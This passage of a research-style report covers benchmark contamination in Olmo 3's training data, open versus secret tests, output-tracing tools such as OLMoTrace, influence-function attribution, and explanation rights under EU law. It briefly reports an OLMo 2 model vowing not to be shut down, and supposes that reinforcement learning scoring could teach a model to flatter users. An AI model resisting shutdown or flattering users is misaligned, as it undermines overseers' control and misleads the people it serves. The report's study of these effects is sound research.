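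The Olmo team tried to remove test questions from its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a program that checks passages at intervals throughout the training text for matches with a test, then closely examines the text around each match and calculates a contamination score. The team concentrated on midtraining, a late stage of pre-training, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end. It removed text that matched any part of a test, including parts the test's makers had intended for training.

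Programs like this look for shared wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. An item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one question in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data contained a function that does this by another method and with other variable names.

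The researchers examined all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the material that turns a raw model into an assistant) and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used embedding search to find the items closest to each test question, then had a language model judge whether about 100 of these from each of five datasets were equivalent to the question. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

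Standard filters would have removed few of these equivalents. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several filters, and the most effective was the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, which looks for shared runs of 50 characters. It caught 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo 3's filter caught 5.8% and 0.1%, and Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 caught less than 1% of either. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

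The finding for MBPP is more secure than the one for CodeForces. In a check against 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that error rate, a judge would find at least one "equivalent" among 100 unrelated items more than 99% of the time. A stronger model rechecked every pair that the judge had flagged, and the 76% figure depends on how many mistakes that model missed. A few mistakes hardly affect the MBPP finding, because about 40% of the candidates were equivalents. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pre-training data and the judge missed some real matches.

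These equivalents may not all be leaks. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so a large collection of Python code would normally include it, and someone who learned it from a textbook could fairly claim to know how to do it. The definition of an equivalent is also broad, since it includes training items that pose a more general problem than the test question.

The study also found that the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports its model's score. Because the text was identical, this finding didn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether two puzzles were similar. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

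### How much leaked questions raise scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of each, using either exact copies of the questions or rewritten equivalents. They then tested the model on both halves. The third test, MuSR, contains questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. Where the researchers tried several ways of rewriting the questions, the table gives the range of results.

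| Test | Score before | After exact copies (trained half / other half) | After equivalents (trained half / other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |

Olmo 3 improved as much on MuSR questions it had never seen as on those it had trained on, so it can't simply have memorized answers. Fine-tuning it on items that were close to MuSR questions but not equivalent barely changed the score. Some of the gain may come from the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Solutions from a better teacher model produced larger gains, which suggests that Olmo 3 was partly learning how a stronger model reasons about MuSR's stories.

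These runs used far more test material than a developer would include by accident. To estimate a natural rate, the researchers took the 0.1% of training items closest to each MBPP problem. About 40% of these were equivalents, or 4 per 10,000 training examples for each problem. This rate is high, because with about 420 problems, one training example in six would be equivalent to some MBPP problem, unless many examples match several problems.

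They then applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural equivalents in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples. Of these, 500 were rewritten MuSR questions, four for each of the 125 questions in one half. After ten passes through the data, the models scored higher on the other half than the same models fine-tuned on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 points for Qwen3 and 11.4 points for Qwen3.5.

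The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest of the three. After five passes, its contaminated and clean versions did equally well on the unseen questions, while both Qwen models already showed a clear gain. Part of Olmo 3's later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contamination rate also came from one test and was applied to another, so the 10 to 11 points show what contamination at that rate can do but do not measure how inflated any published score is.

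Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the gains are shallow, meaning that a model improves on one test without improving at the ability the test is named after. To show this, they gave each model a different test of a similar ability as a control. They admit that the controls were poor. The control for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before fine-tuning, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing. A flat score on a test that hard for the model is weak evidence that it has learned nothing general. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

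HumanEval, another programming test, was a suitable control for MBPP, and the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on equivalents. This was the only case where the control suited the test, and the model seems to have become better at programming in general. That is evidence against calling the gains shallow, but it doesn't undermine the finding that equivalents can raise scores. The researchers recommend that developers report a control on which the model scores well above chance. Developers could do this without publishing any training data.

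Contamination does not always raise a score. Olmo 3 had trained on copies of half of ZebraLogic and still scored only 36.9%. Fine-tuning on equivalents of those puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. In the MuSR runs at the natural rate, exact copies gave Olmo 3 essentially no gain on the unseen half, although they helped both Qwen models. Someone who finds test questions in a corpus therefore can't subtract a standard correction from the score. To measure the effect, they would have to train the model with and without those questions, which few people can afford for a large model.

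If a test like MBPP is the evidence, equivalents of its questions in the training data weaken a claim that a model can solve problems unlike any it has seen, but not a claim that it can write short Python functions of a familiar kind. Some people think such equivalents matter little in practice, because a model trained on examples of every common task will handle common tasks for customers, whether or not it can generalize far beyond them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that training for common tasks is a reasonable aim, but want developers to state it openly.

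Findings like these could discourage developers from publishing their data, as the auditors of CommonPool also feared. Olmo 3 now has a documented leak, while a company that keeps its data secret may have a worse one that outsiders cannot look for. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. Publishing the data also helped the developer, because outsiders found an error that it could then correct.

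### Open tests and secret tests

Publishing a test lets outsiders repeat it and examine its questions, but it also puts the questions on the web, where developers collect training data. Secret tests like CAISI's avoid this, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them.

SWE-bench Verified, for some time a leading test of programming ability, took its 500 problems from real faults in public software, so the solutions were public too. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

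The two faults are arguments for opposite policies on publishing tests. Models could see the problems because they were public, but an auditor could find the faulty grading only by reading the problems and the grading code, which were also public. A secret test would have leaked less, but it might have gone on marking correct solutions wrong for years without anyone outside knowing.

The maker of a secret test can offer other evidence that its questions are sound. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test, and at least two solved it. This makes impossible or wrongly graded tasks unlikely, though readers still have to trust ARC Prize's account of the results.

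A held-out set, which the organizers never publish, gives the most protection when the organizers can run the system themselves, offline. ARC Prize's annual contest on ARC-AGI-2 works this way. Entrants submit programs, which the organizers score offline on private tasks. The winning programs are open source, so outsiders can read them even though the test stays private. A closed commercial model can't be tested this way, because every question has to go to the company's computers. ARC Prize calls the games it uses for those models "semi-private".

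Repeated attempts also make scores on a held-out set less reliable, even if nobody sees a question. If 100 equally good programs each take a 500-question test on which their true score is 70%, the highest score will be about 75% by luck alone. The 2026 contests drew 98,208 entries, according to Faisal. Contests usually deal with this problem by showing entrants their scores on one hidden set and deciding the winner on another.

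A more serious weakness is that a developer can train on a test's published examples and do well on its hidden questions. Test makers often publish some questions as examples and hold back others of the same kind, which prevents a model from memorizing the hidden answers. But when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of MuSR, its score on the other half rose by about 21 points. The hidden questions therefore need to differ in kind from the public ones, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge from the examples what the test measures.

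Another option is delayed release, in which the test's maker keeps the questions secret while the test is in use and publishes them, with the grading code and the transcripts, when it retires the test. If it publishes a hash of the files at the start, outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't swapped the questions. This allows almost as full a check as an open test, but a buyer or regulator who relied on the score may learn that the grading was faulty only after the model has been replaced.

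Renewal means replacing the questions regularly, preferably with material newer than the model's training data. New questions can't have leaked word for word, and the maker can publish each old set. But each new set needs testing. ARC Prize tried out the ARC-AGI-3 games on about 500 people before launch. Makers also have to work quickly. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by November a model had scored 100% on it, though only in the adapted setup. ARC Prize plans to launch its successor in early 2027. New questions can also still be equivalent to ones in the training data. If next year's exercises again ask for short Python functions, the training data will probably contain most of them in some form.

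Changing the questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare, because a model that scores 10 points lower may have been given harder questions. Evaluators can fix this by running the older models on the new questions too. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights and the software that runs them, but a closed model can be tested only until the company withdraws that version.

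## Tracing a model's output back to its training data

Open training data lets people look up part of the reason a model gave a certain answer. A search can show which training documents contain the words of the answer. Finding out which documents caused the model to give that answer takes an experiment or an estimate, and it is easy to mistake a document with matching words for a cause.

### Finding documents with the same words

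The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers a tool called OLMoTrace alongside its Olmo models. The tool shows users which parts of a model's answer occur word for word in the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the post-training data.

*OLMoTrace* explains that the program first finds every stretch of the answer that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching stretch. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or start or stop in the middle of a word. For each position in the answer, the program searches the sorted index behind infini-gram for all the text from there to the end. The training data rarely contains the whole string, but one of the two entries next to where it would fall in the sorted order shares the longest possible opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest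 match.

Next, the program keeps the stretches that look least likely to occur by chance. It estimates this by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, which favours long stretches with uncommon words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's tests, gives 23 stretches.

It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more, and merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query. BM25 scores the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The user sees the matching stretches highlighted, with the documents listed beside them.

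The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to find stretches of a model's output that also appear in its training data, along with the documents that contain them. Ai2 had another language model grade the results for 98 conversations, which rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, meaning roughly that they were on the right topic. These documents can help users check facts. For example, when a model wrote a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, the user could open a web page with the same words and judge whether to trust that page. But *OLMoTrace* warns users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

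Ai2 was less careful when it announced Olmo 3, promising that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) tested this by asking the model for a short biography of himself, as he describes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which appeared in a text about another man. Willison found the results disappointing because none of the documents related to him.

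This was one test, but the failure is easy to explain. If the model invented Willison's link with Cohere, no training document contains it, and the tool can match only the stock phrases around it. Thousands of biographies use those phrases, so a model trained on many of them will produce the same words without copying any particular one. The tool's filter doesn't reliably remove these coincidences because it estimates a phrase's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its separate words, which makes a stock phrase of fairly uncommon words seem rarer than it is. Willison could have learned more by searching the corpus for his own name near "Cohere". If that search found nothing, the model probably made up the connection.

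Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs shared.

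### Removing documents and retraining

A document can match an output perfectly and still have had little effect on it. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) planted copies of maths problems in a fine-tuning corpus and tested several ways of finding them. A method that looks for similar text found the copy for 90% of the problems that the model had memorized and for 94% of those it had not. The copy was in the data either way, so finding it did not show whether the model had learned from it.

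A document caused an output if the output would have been different without it. The direct test is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two models. Researchers usually compare their loss on the output, which is higher when a model assigns the output a lower probability. If the loss is higher without the document, the document made the output more likely.

Nobody can run this test for each of 3.2 billion documents. Even for one document, chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of removing it. The test is also misleading when many documents contain the same information. Suppose fifty articles say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Removing any one of them would probably change nothing, so each would appear to have no influence, although the model learned the fact from the fifty together.

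Researchers can instead remove a whole source from the training data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares models trained on Dolma, an open corpus, with models trained on versions that leave out Reddit, computer code or other parts. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, the model trained on the full corpus scored 56.2%, where 50% would mean no preference. The score was 56.3% without Reddit and 55.3% without Flan, a collection of instruction-following examples. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the results give no sign that any of the removed sources caused the bias. A user who found a sexist Reddit post that matched a model's answer could easily have concluded that Reddit was the cause.

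### Estimating the effect of a removal

Training data attribution tries to estimate which training examples caused a model to behave as it did, usually without retraining. The best-known method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it as

*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

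Here *z* is a training example, *z′* is the output to explain and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss on *z* changes as that weight changes. The Hessian, *H*, is a table showing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. The losses, gradients and Hessian are all calculated using the finished model's weights.

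The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the example *z* pulls on the weights during training. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move without that pull, and multiplying by ∇*L*(*z′*) turns that movement into a change in the loss on the output. Dividing by *n*, the number of training examples, gives the estimated rise in loss from removing *z*.

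A model could have a single weight, the number of days it predicts every patient will stay in hospital. Of the ten patients in its training data, nine stayed 2 days and one stayed 12. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the weight to the average, 3 days. If a new patient stays 4 days, the loss on her is ½ × (3 − 4)², or 0.5.

With this loss, the gradient is the prediction minus the true value, and *H* is 1. The gradient is 3 − 4 = −1 for the new patient and 3 − 12 = −9 for the 12-day patient. The influence is (−1) × 1 × (−9) = 9, and dividing by ten gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.9. The same calculation for a 2-day patient gives −0.1. This model is small enough to retrain, so the estimates are easy to check.

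| Patient removed | New prediction | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12-day stay | 2 days | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| One 2-day stay | 3.11 days | −0.1 | −0.105 |

The estimate has the right sign in both cases. It is very close when the removal barely changes the weight, but much too low when the removal changes the weight a lot.

The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. *H* also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries. So researchers use approximations. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three of them. GradSim leaves *H* out and compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates *H* from correlations between gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller tables for each layer.

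### Agreement with actual retraining

Dagli and colleagues measured how well attribution scores predict what happens when a model trains on different subsets of its data. For each output, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual effects across 256 subsets, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Their largest model had 1.38 billion weights and trained on 18 billion tokens. These are the results for four of the methods on that model, averaged over 500 outputs:

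| Method | What it compares | Correlation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.09 | 8 hours |
| LoGRA | Gradients | 0.11 | 52 hours (estimated from a partial run) |
| GTE | Similar meaning | 0.13 | 3 hours |
| STRIDE | Effects on activations | 0.17 | 10 hours |

STRIDE, a method from Dagli and colleagues, learns small adjustments to the model's activations, each of which imitates training on a random subset of the data. To explain an output, it applies each adjustment, records how the loss changes, and searches for a few training examples whose presence or absence in the subsets would account for those changes. The method assumes that the effects of separate examples are additive.

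Even the best of these correlations, 0.17, is low. Its square is about 0.03, so the scores account for roughly 3% of the variation between subsets. Some of the rest may be chance variation in training, which no method could predict. GTE did slightly better than LoGRA in a fraction of the time, even though it only compares the meaning of texts and uses no information about the model.

With agreement this weak, a plausible attribution can easily be wrong. Dagli and colleagues gave an OLMo 2 model the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued with a vow not to be silenced or stopped. STRIDE traced this to advice for federal contractors on what to do in a US government shutdown. That document may have influenced the output, but testing this would require removing it and retraining the model.

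Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the methods find the right kind of document. They trained small models on a full corpus and on a version without a certain grammatical construction or fact. For questions that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained what had been removed. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while BM25, which counts shared words, reached 100%.

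Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and in models trained on Wikipedia at most 26% did. With K-FAC, two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one part, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These figures may understate how well the methods work, because the researchers counted a sentence that mentions only Paris as a miss, even though it could have helped the model learn the fact.

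Their retraining results also make it doubtful that most facts have a few identifiable sources. For each fact, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of it and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned only one. After retraining, the model's accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can apparently answer many questions about these facts correctly by using related facts, or by favouring names that appear often in its training data.

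In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts and controlled how many documents taught each one, so they knew exactly which documents were the sources. When one document taught a fact, an attribution method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When fifty documents did, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% in the same comparison. Documents that resembled the question but didn't answer it reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

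Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way these methods score a document. Only a few tokens state the fact, but the methods average over the whole text. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. A token that the model gives a probability of 99% counts for a hundredth of what it would under the loss they recommend, although it may be the one that states the fact. In one test, changing the loss and scoring only the ten strongest tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%. The test measured whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing them. But the new loss also improved results on a separate benchmark that involved retraining.

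In another experiment, attribution did find examples that affected the models' output. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on false facts, for example with Italy changed to Canada. For each name, researchers removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the models. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often, and attribution methods worked better than simpler searches. A few planted examples are the easiest case, though, because the model can learn each false fact from fewer other documents.

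Most of this work is still done far below the scale of current models because it takes so much computation. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 300 times as many as Dagli and colleagues' largest model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that LoRIF has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights by storing a compressed gradient for each example. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights, but traces their outputs only to the published fine-tuning conversations. At these sizes, researchers can calculate scores, but the hundreds of training runs needed to check them are hardly feasible. Methods that follow the training run step by step, such as MAGIC, could more closely match the effects of removing training examples. However, *Data Attribution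 via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that they need a lot of computation to explain many outputs separately.

### Three studies that Ai2 cites

Researchers can also use open data to explain a general pattern in a model's behaviour without tracing any single output to particular training data. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several such studies: the one by Spiesberger and colleagues on reworded test questions, and others on clinical bias, knowledge cutoffs and drug names. It calls a fully open model "essential" to all of them. The studies only partly support this claim, and Ai2 has an interest in it because it makes the Olmo models and was arguing for policies that support open research.

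In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of several diseases. In the descriptions of sarcoidosis patients, 98% were women, compared with about 64% of actual patients in the United States. The researchers then copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into one middle layer of the model while it wrote. When they at least doubled the strength of those activations, every patient it described was a man.

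They used a similar technique to look for bias in medical judgments. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed words that revealed the patients' gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. With activations for "female" instead of "male", the model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often. With activations for "Black" instead of "white", the difference was 8.25 points. Both figures varied a good deal with the wording of the question.

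This study needed the model's weights but not its training data. Ahsan and colleagues chose OLMo because they could not inspect GPT-4's internals, but another open-weight model could have worked. A follow-up, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), used Google's Gemma 2, whose training data is not public. Because OLMo's training data is open, Ahsan and colleagues could also have counted how often its documents about sarcoidosis describe women, but they did not.

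*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), the knowledge cutoff study, made much more use of open data. It tested developers' stated cutoffs, the dates after which their models supposedly have no information. The study measured how well each model predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023, and took the best-predicted month as the model's effective cutoff. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

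Anyone with a model's weights can make this measurement, but Cheng and colleagues needed the training data to explain the result. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens for copies of the pages. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text they found in RedPajama's data was from before 2023, because web crawls pick up old copies from other sites. Programs for removing duplicates had missed many of these copies because they differed slightly, sometimes only in spacing.

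Cheng and colleagues could also check this explanation by comparing models trained with and without extra copies of the same text. One set of Pythia models was trained on the Pile, whose makers deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. These models best predicted pages from that month. A second set, trained without the extra copies, had an earlier effective cutoff. So the number of copies seems to affect which version a model learns. This study supports Ai2's case for open data, though most of the models it examined came from other developers.

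More recent work also suggests caution about stated cutoff dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff.

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know individual drugs or guess from parts of their names. Many drug names have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Several of the ten models tested often described invented names like "dimicillin" as real medicines.

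They then measured how much a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name. Suppose a model picks the right definition with a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when the whole name is invented. The ending then accounts for (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference in probability between the real name and the invented one. By this measure, Olmo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 120 of 653 drugs and on the full name for 115. For most of the others, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

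Because Olmo's training data is public, Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug appeared in it. In the multiple-choice test, Olmo relied more on the endings of drugs it had seen less often. The correlation was only −0.21, and it nearly disappeared with open-ended questions. The researchers did not retrain the model with more or fewer mentions of a drug, so they can't say that rarity caused the guessing. Olmo's checkpoints also showed that the model began to respond to endings early in training and learned full names later. Only the counts and the checkpoint analysis needed a fully open model.

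Asking Olmo to explain its answers would not have revealed the habit. In a sample of 70 drugs for which it relied on the ending, it chose the right definition 56 times, but only three of its explanations mentioned the ending.

### Behaviour that leaves no matching text

Some training changes a model's behaviour without using text that resembles the new behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers. Developers can publish the questions and the scoring code, but the answers are available only if somebody saved them. If the scoring favoured flattery, the model could learn to flatter users even though no published example contained flattery. Dagli and colleagues say that STRIDE does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

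Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, as in the experiments where a model came to favour cats after training on lists of numbers. An influence function could give those lists a high score because it compares gradients rather than words. But the score alone would not show how training on the lists produced this preference.

Published checkpoints help narrow the search. If a model flatters people after reinforcement learning but not before, an investigator should start with the scoring code. The earlier data may still matter, because the model probably learned how to flatter from ordinary text, and reinforcement learning then made it do so more often. To separate the two effects, the investigator would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with a different scoring rule. This takes much less compute than training the whole model again, but it is possible only if the developer has published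 the earlier checkpoint, the questions and the code.

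## Where open data and explainability part ways

Open data mainly helps researchers, who trace outputs to training data to learn how a model works. Explainability mainly helps people such as rejected loan applicants, who usually want to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are correct and how to contest the decision. The two come from different traditions, and either can exist without the other, but policy documents tend to put them together. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent documents on AI strategy mentioned "transparency or explainability".

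### Origins and remedies

Open data grew out of open government and open science. In December 2007, about thirty campaigners met in Sebastopol, California, and drew up eight principles for government data, including that it be complete and available to anyone without registration. Scientists share data because nobody can repeat an analysis without it. In both traditions, the publisher doesn't choose the readers or ask what they want the data for. When the data is flawed, the usual remedy is public criticism followed by a correction, as when LAION removed links from its dataset after outsiders had found abuse images.

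Explainability comes partly from machine learning and partly from data protection law. In the 1970s, doctors could ask MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, how it had reached a conclusion, and it would list the rules it had applied. A neural network has no such list, so researchers developed methods of estimating what influenced its output. In data protection law, a 1995 European directive gave people a right to know the logic behind automated decisions about them. The remedies are for the individual, who can correct an error, ask for a human to look at the case or challenge the result.

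A bank can explain a refused loan without publishing anything. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons. O'Shaughnessy describes one method accepted in the official notes, naming the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the average is 60 points for length of employment and 45 for payment history, and one applicant scored 20 and 40. The bank would name length of employment first. She may be able to act on this reason, but she can't check it, because only the bank has the averages.

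If a bank published every loan decision it has made, with the names removed, an applicant it had refused still wouldn't learn why. The records might show that people with short employment histories seldom got loans, but not how much weight the bank's current model gives to employment or what the bank has on file about the applicant.

### One dataset, two hiring models

A company that uses a model to hire people can discriminate or not with the same data. Suppose it publishes the records of 400 former trainees. Each record shows the person's entrance test result, whether they had a career gap, whether they passed the final exam, and whether a manager then offered them a permanent job.

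| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 200 | 200 |
| Had a career gap | 20 | 100 |
| Did well on the entrance test | 120 | 120 |
| Passed the final exam | 120 | 120 |
| Received a job offer | 108 | 60 |

Everyone who did well on the entrance test passed the exam, whether or not they had a career gap. But the managers offered jobs only to those who passed and had no gap.

The company now wants a model that selects new applicants by their test results and work history. If it trains the model to predict who would receive an offer, the model learns to copy the managers. With applicants like the former trainees, it will recommend 54% of the men and 30% of the women. If the company trains it to predict who would pass the exam, the model learns to ignore career gaps and recommends 60% of each. Neither model has any information about an applicant's sex. (The second model is fair only if the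 exam is, which the company would have to check separately.)

The models differ only in the line of training code that names the column to predict. Someone who studies the published file can see that the managers were biased and warn the company not to copy them, but needs the code or the model to find out whether the company did.

Now suppose the company rejects a woman who did well on the test but has a career gap. An accurate explanation would be that the model would have recommended her without the gap, which she could not have learned from the file. But she can't learn from the explanation that half the women had a gap and only a tenth of the men, so she may think the model applies a harsh rule equally to everyone. To recognise the discrimination, she needs both the explanation and the data.

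### What counts as an explanation in law

European law defines most clearly what a company must tell people affected by its fully automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as unable to pay. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

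An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose to a woman it had scored. The expert asked for the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also asked for the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

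The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the assessment it used, which differed from the one it had sent her.

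In the Court's view, then, the formula that the expert needed to check the answer was a poor explanation to give the customer. Publishing a formula with all the data behind it helps a great deal with verification but may explain nothing to her. A short statement such as "with two more years at your address you would have passed" explains the decision well, but she has to take it on trust unless she can run the model on the changed data.

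Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies when the information contains other people's data, as the expert's list of scores would. An Austrian law that normally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk therefore conflicted with the GDPR. Under the ruling, the authority or court can check the company's explanation, but the public can't.

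Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a separate right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used an AI system of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR right is generally limited to fully automated decisions. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may leave it little practical effect.

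Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, but people may be unable to use it before December 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation, published on EUR-Lex, that postpones certain rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of the postponed rules. However, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, they include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore argue that Article 86 will not cover its present hiring system unless the system is significantly redesigned.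 The amendment does not expressly settle the point.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for guidelines that link explanations to complaints, so that a person could learn from an explanation that a system used biased data or had not been properly validated. The hiring example suggests that this is too much to expect of an explanation confined to one person's case. The rejected woman would learn that her career gap counted against her, but the bias is in how the system treated 200 women and 200 men. For BEUC's proposal to work, the explanation would have to include facts about the data, or a regulator would need access to the data.

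### How explanations can mislead

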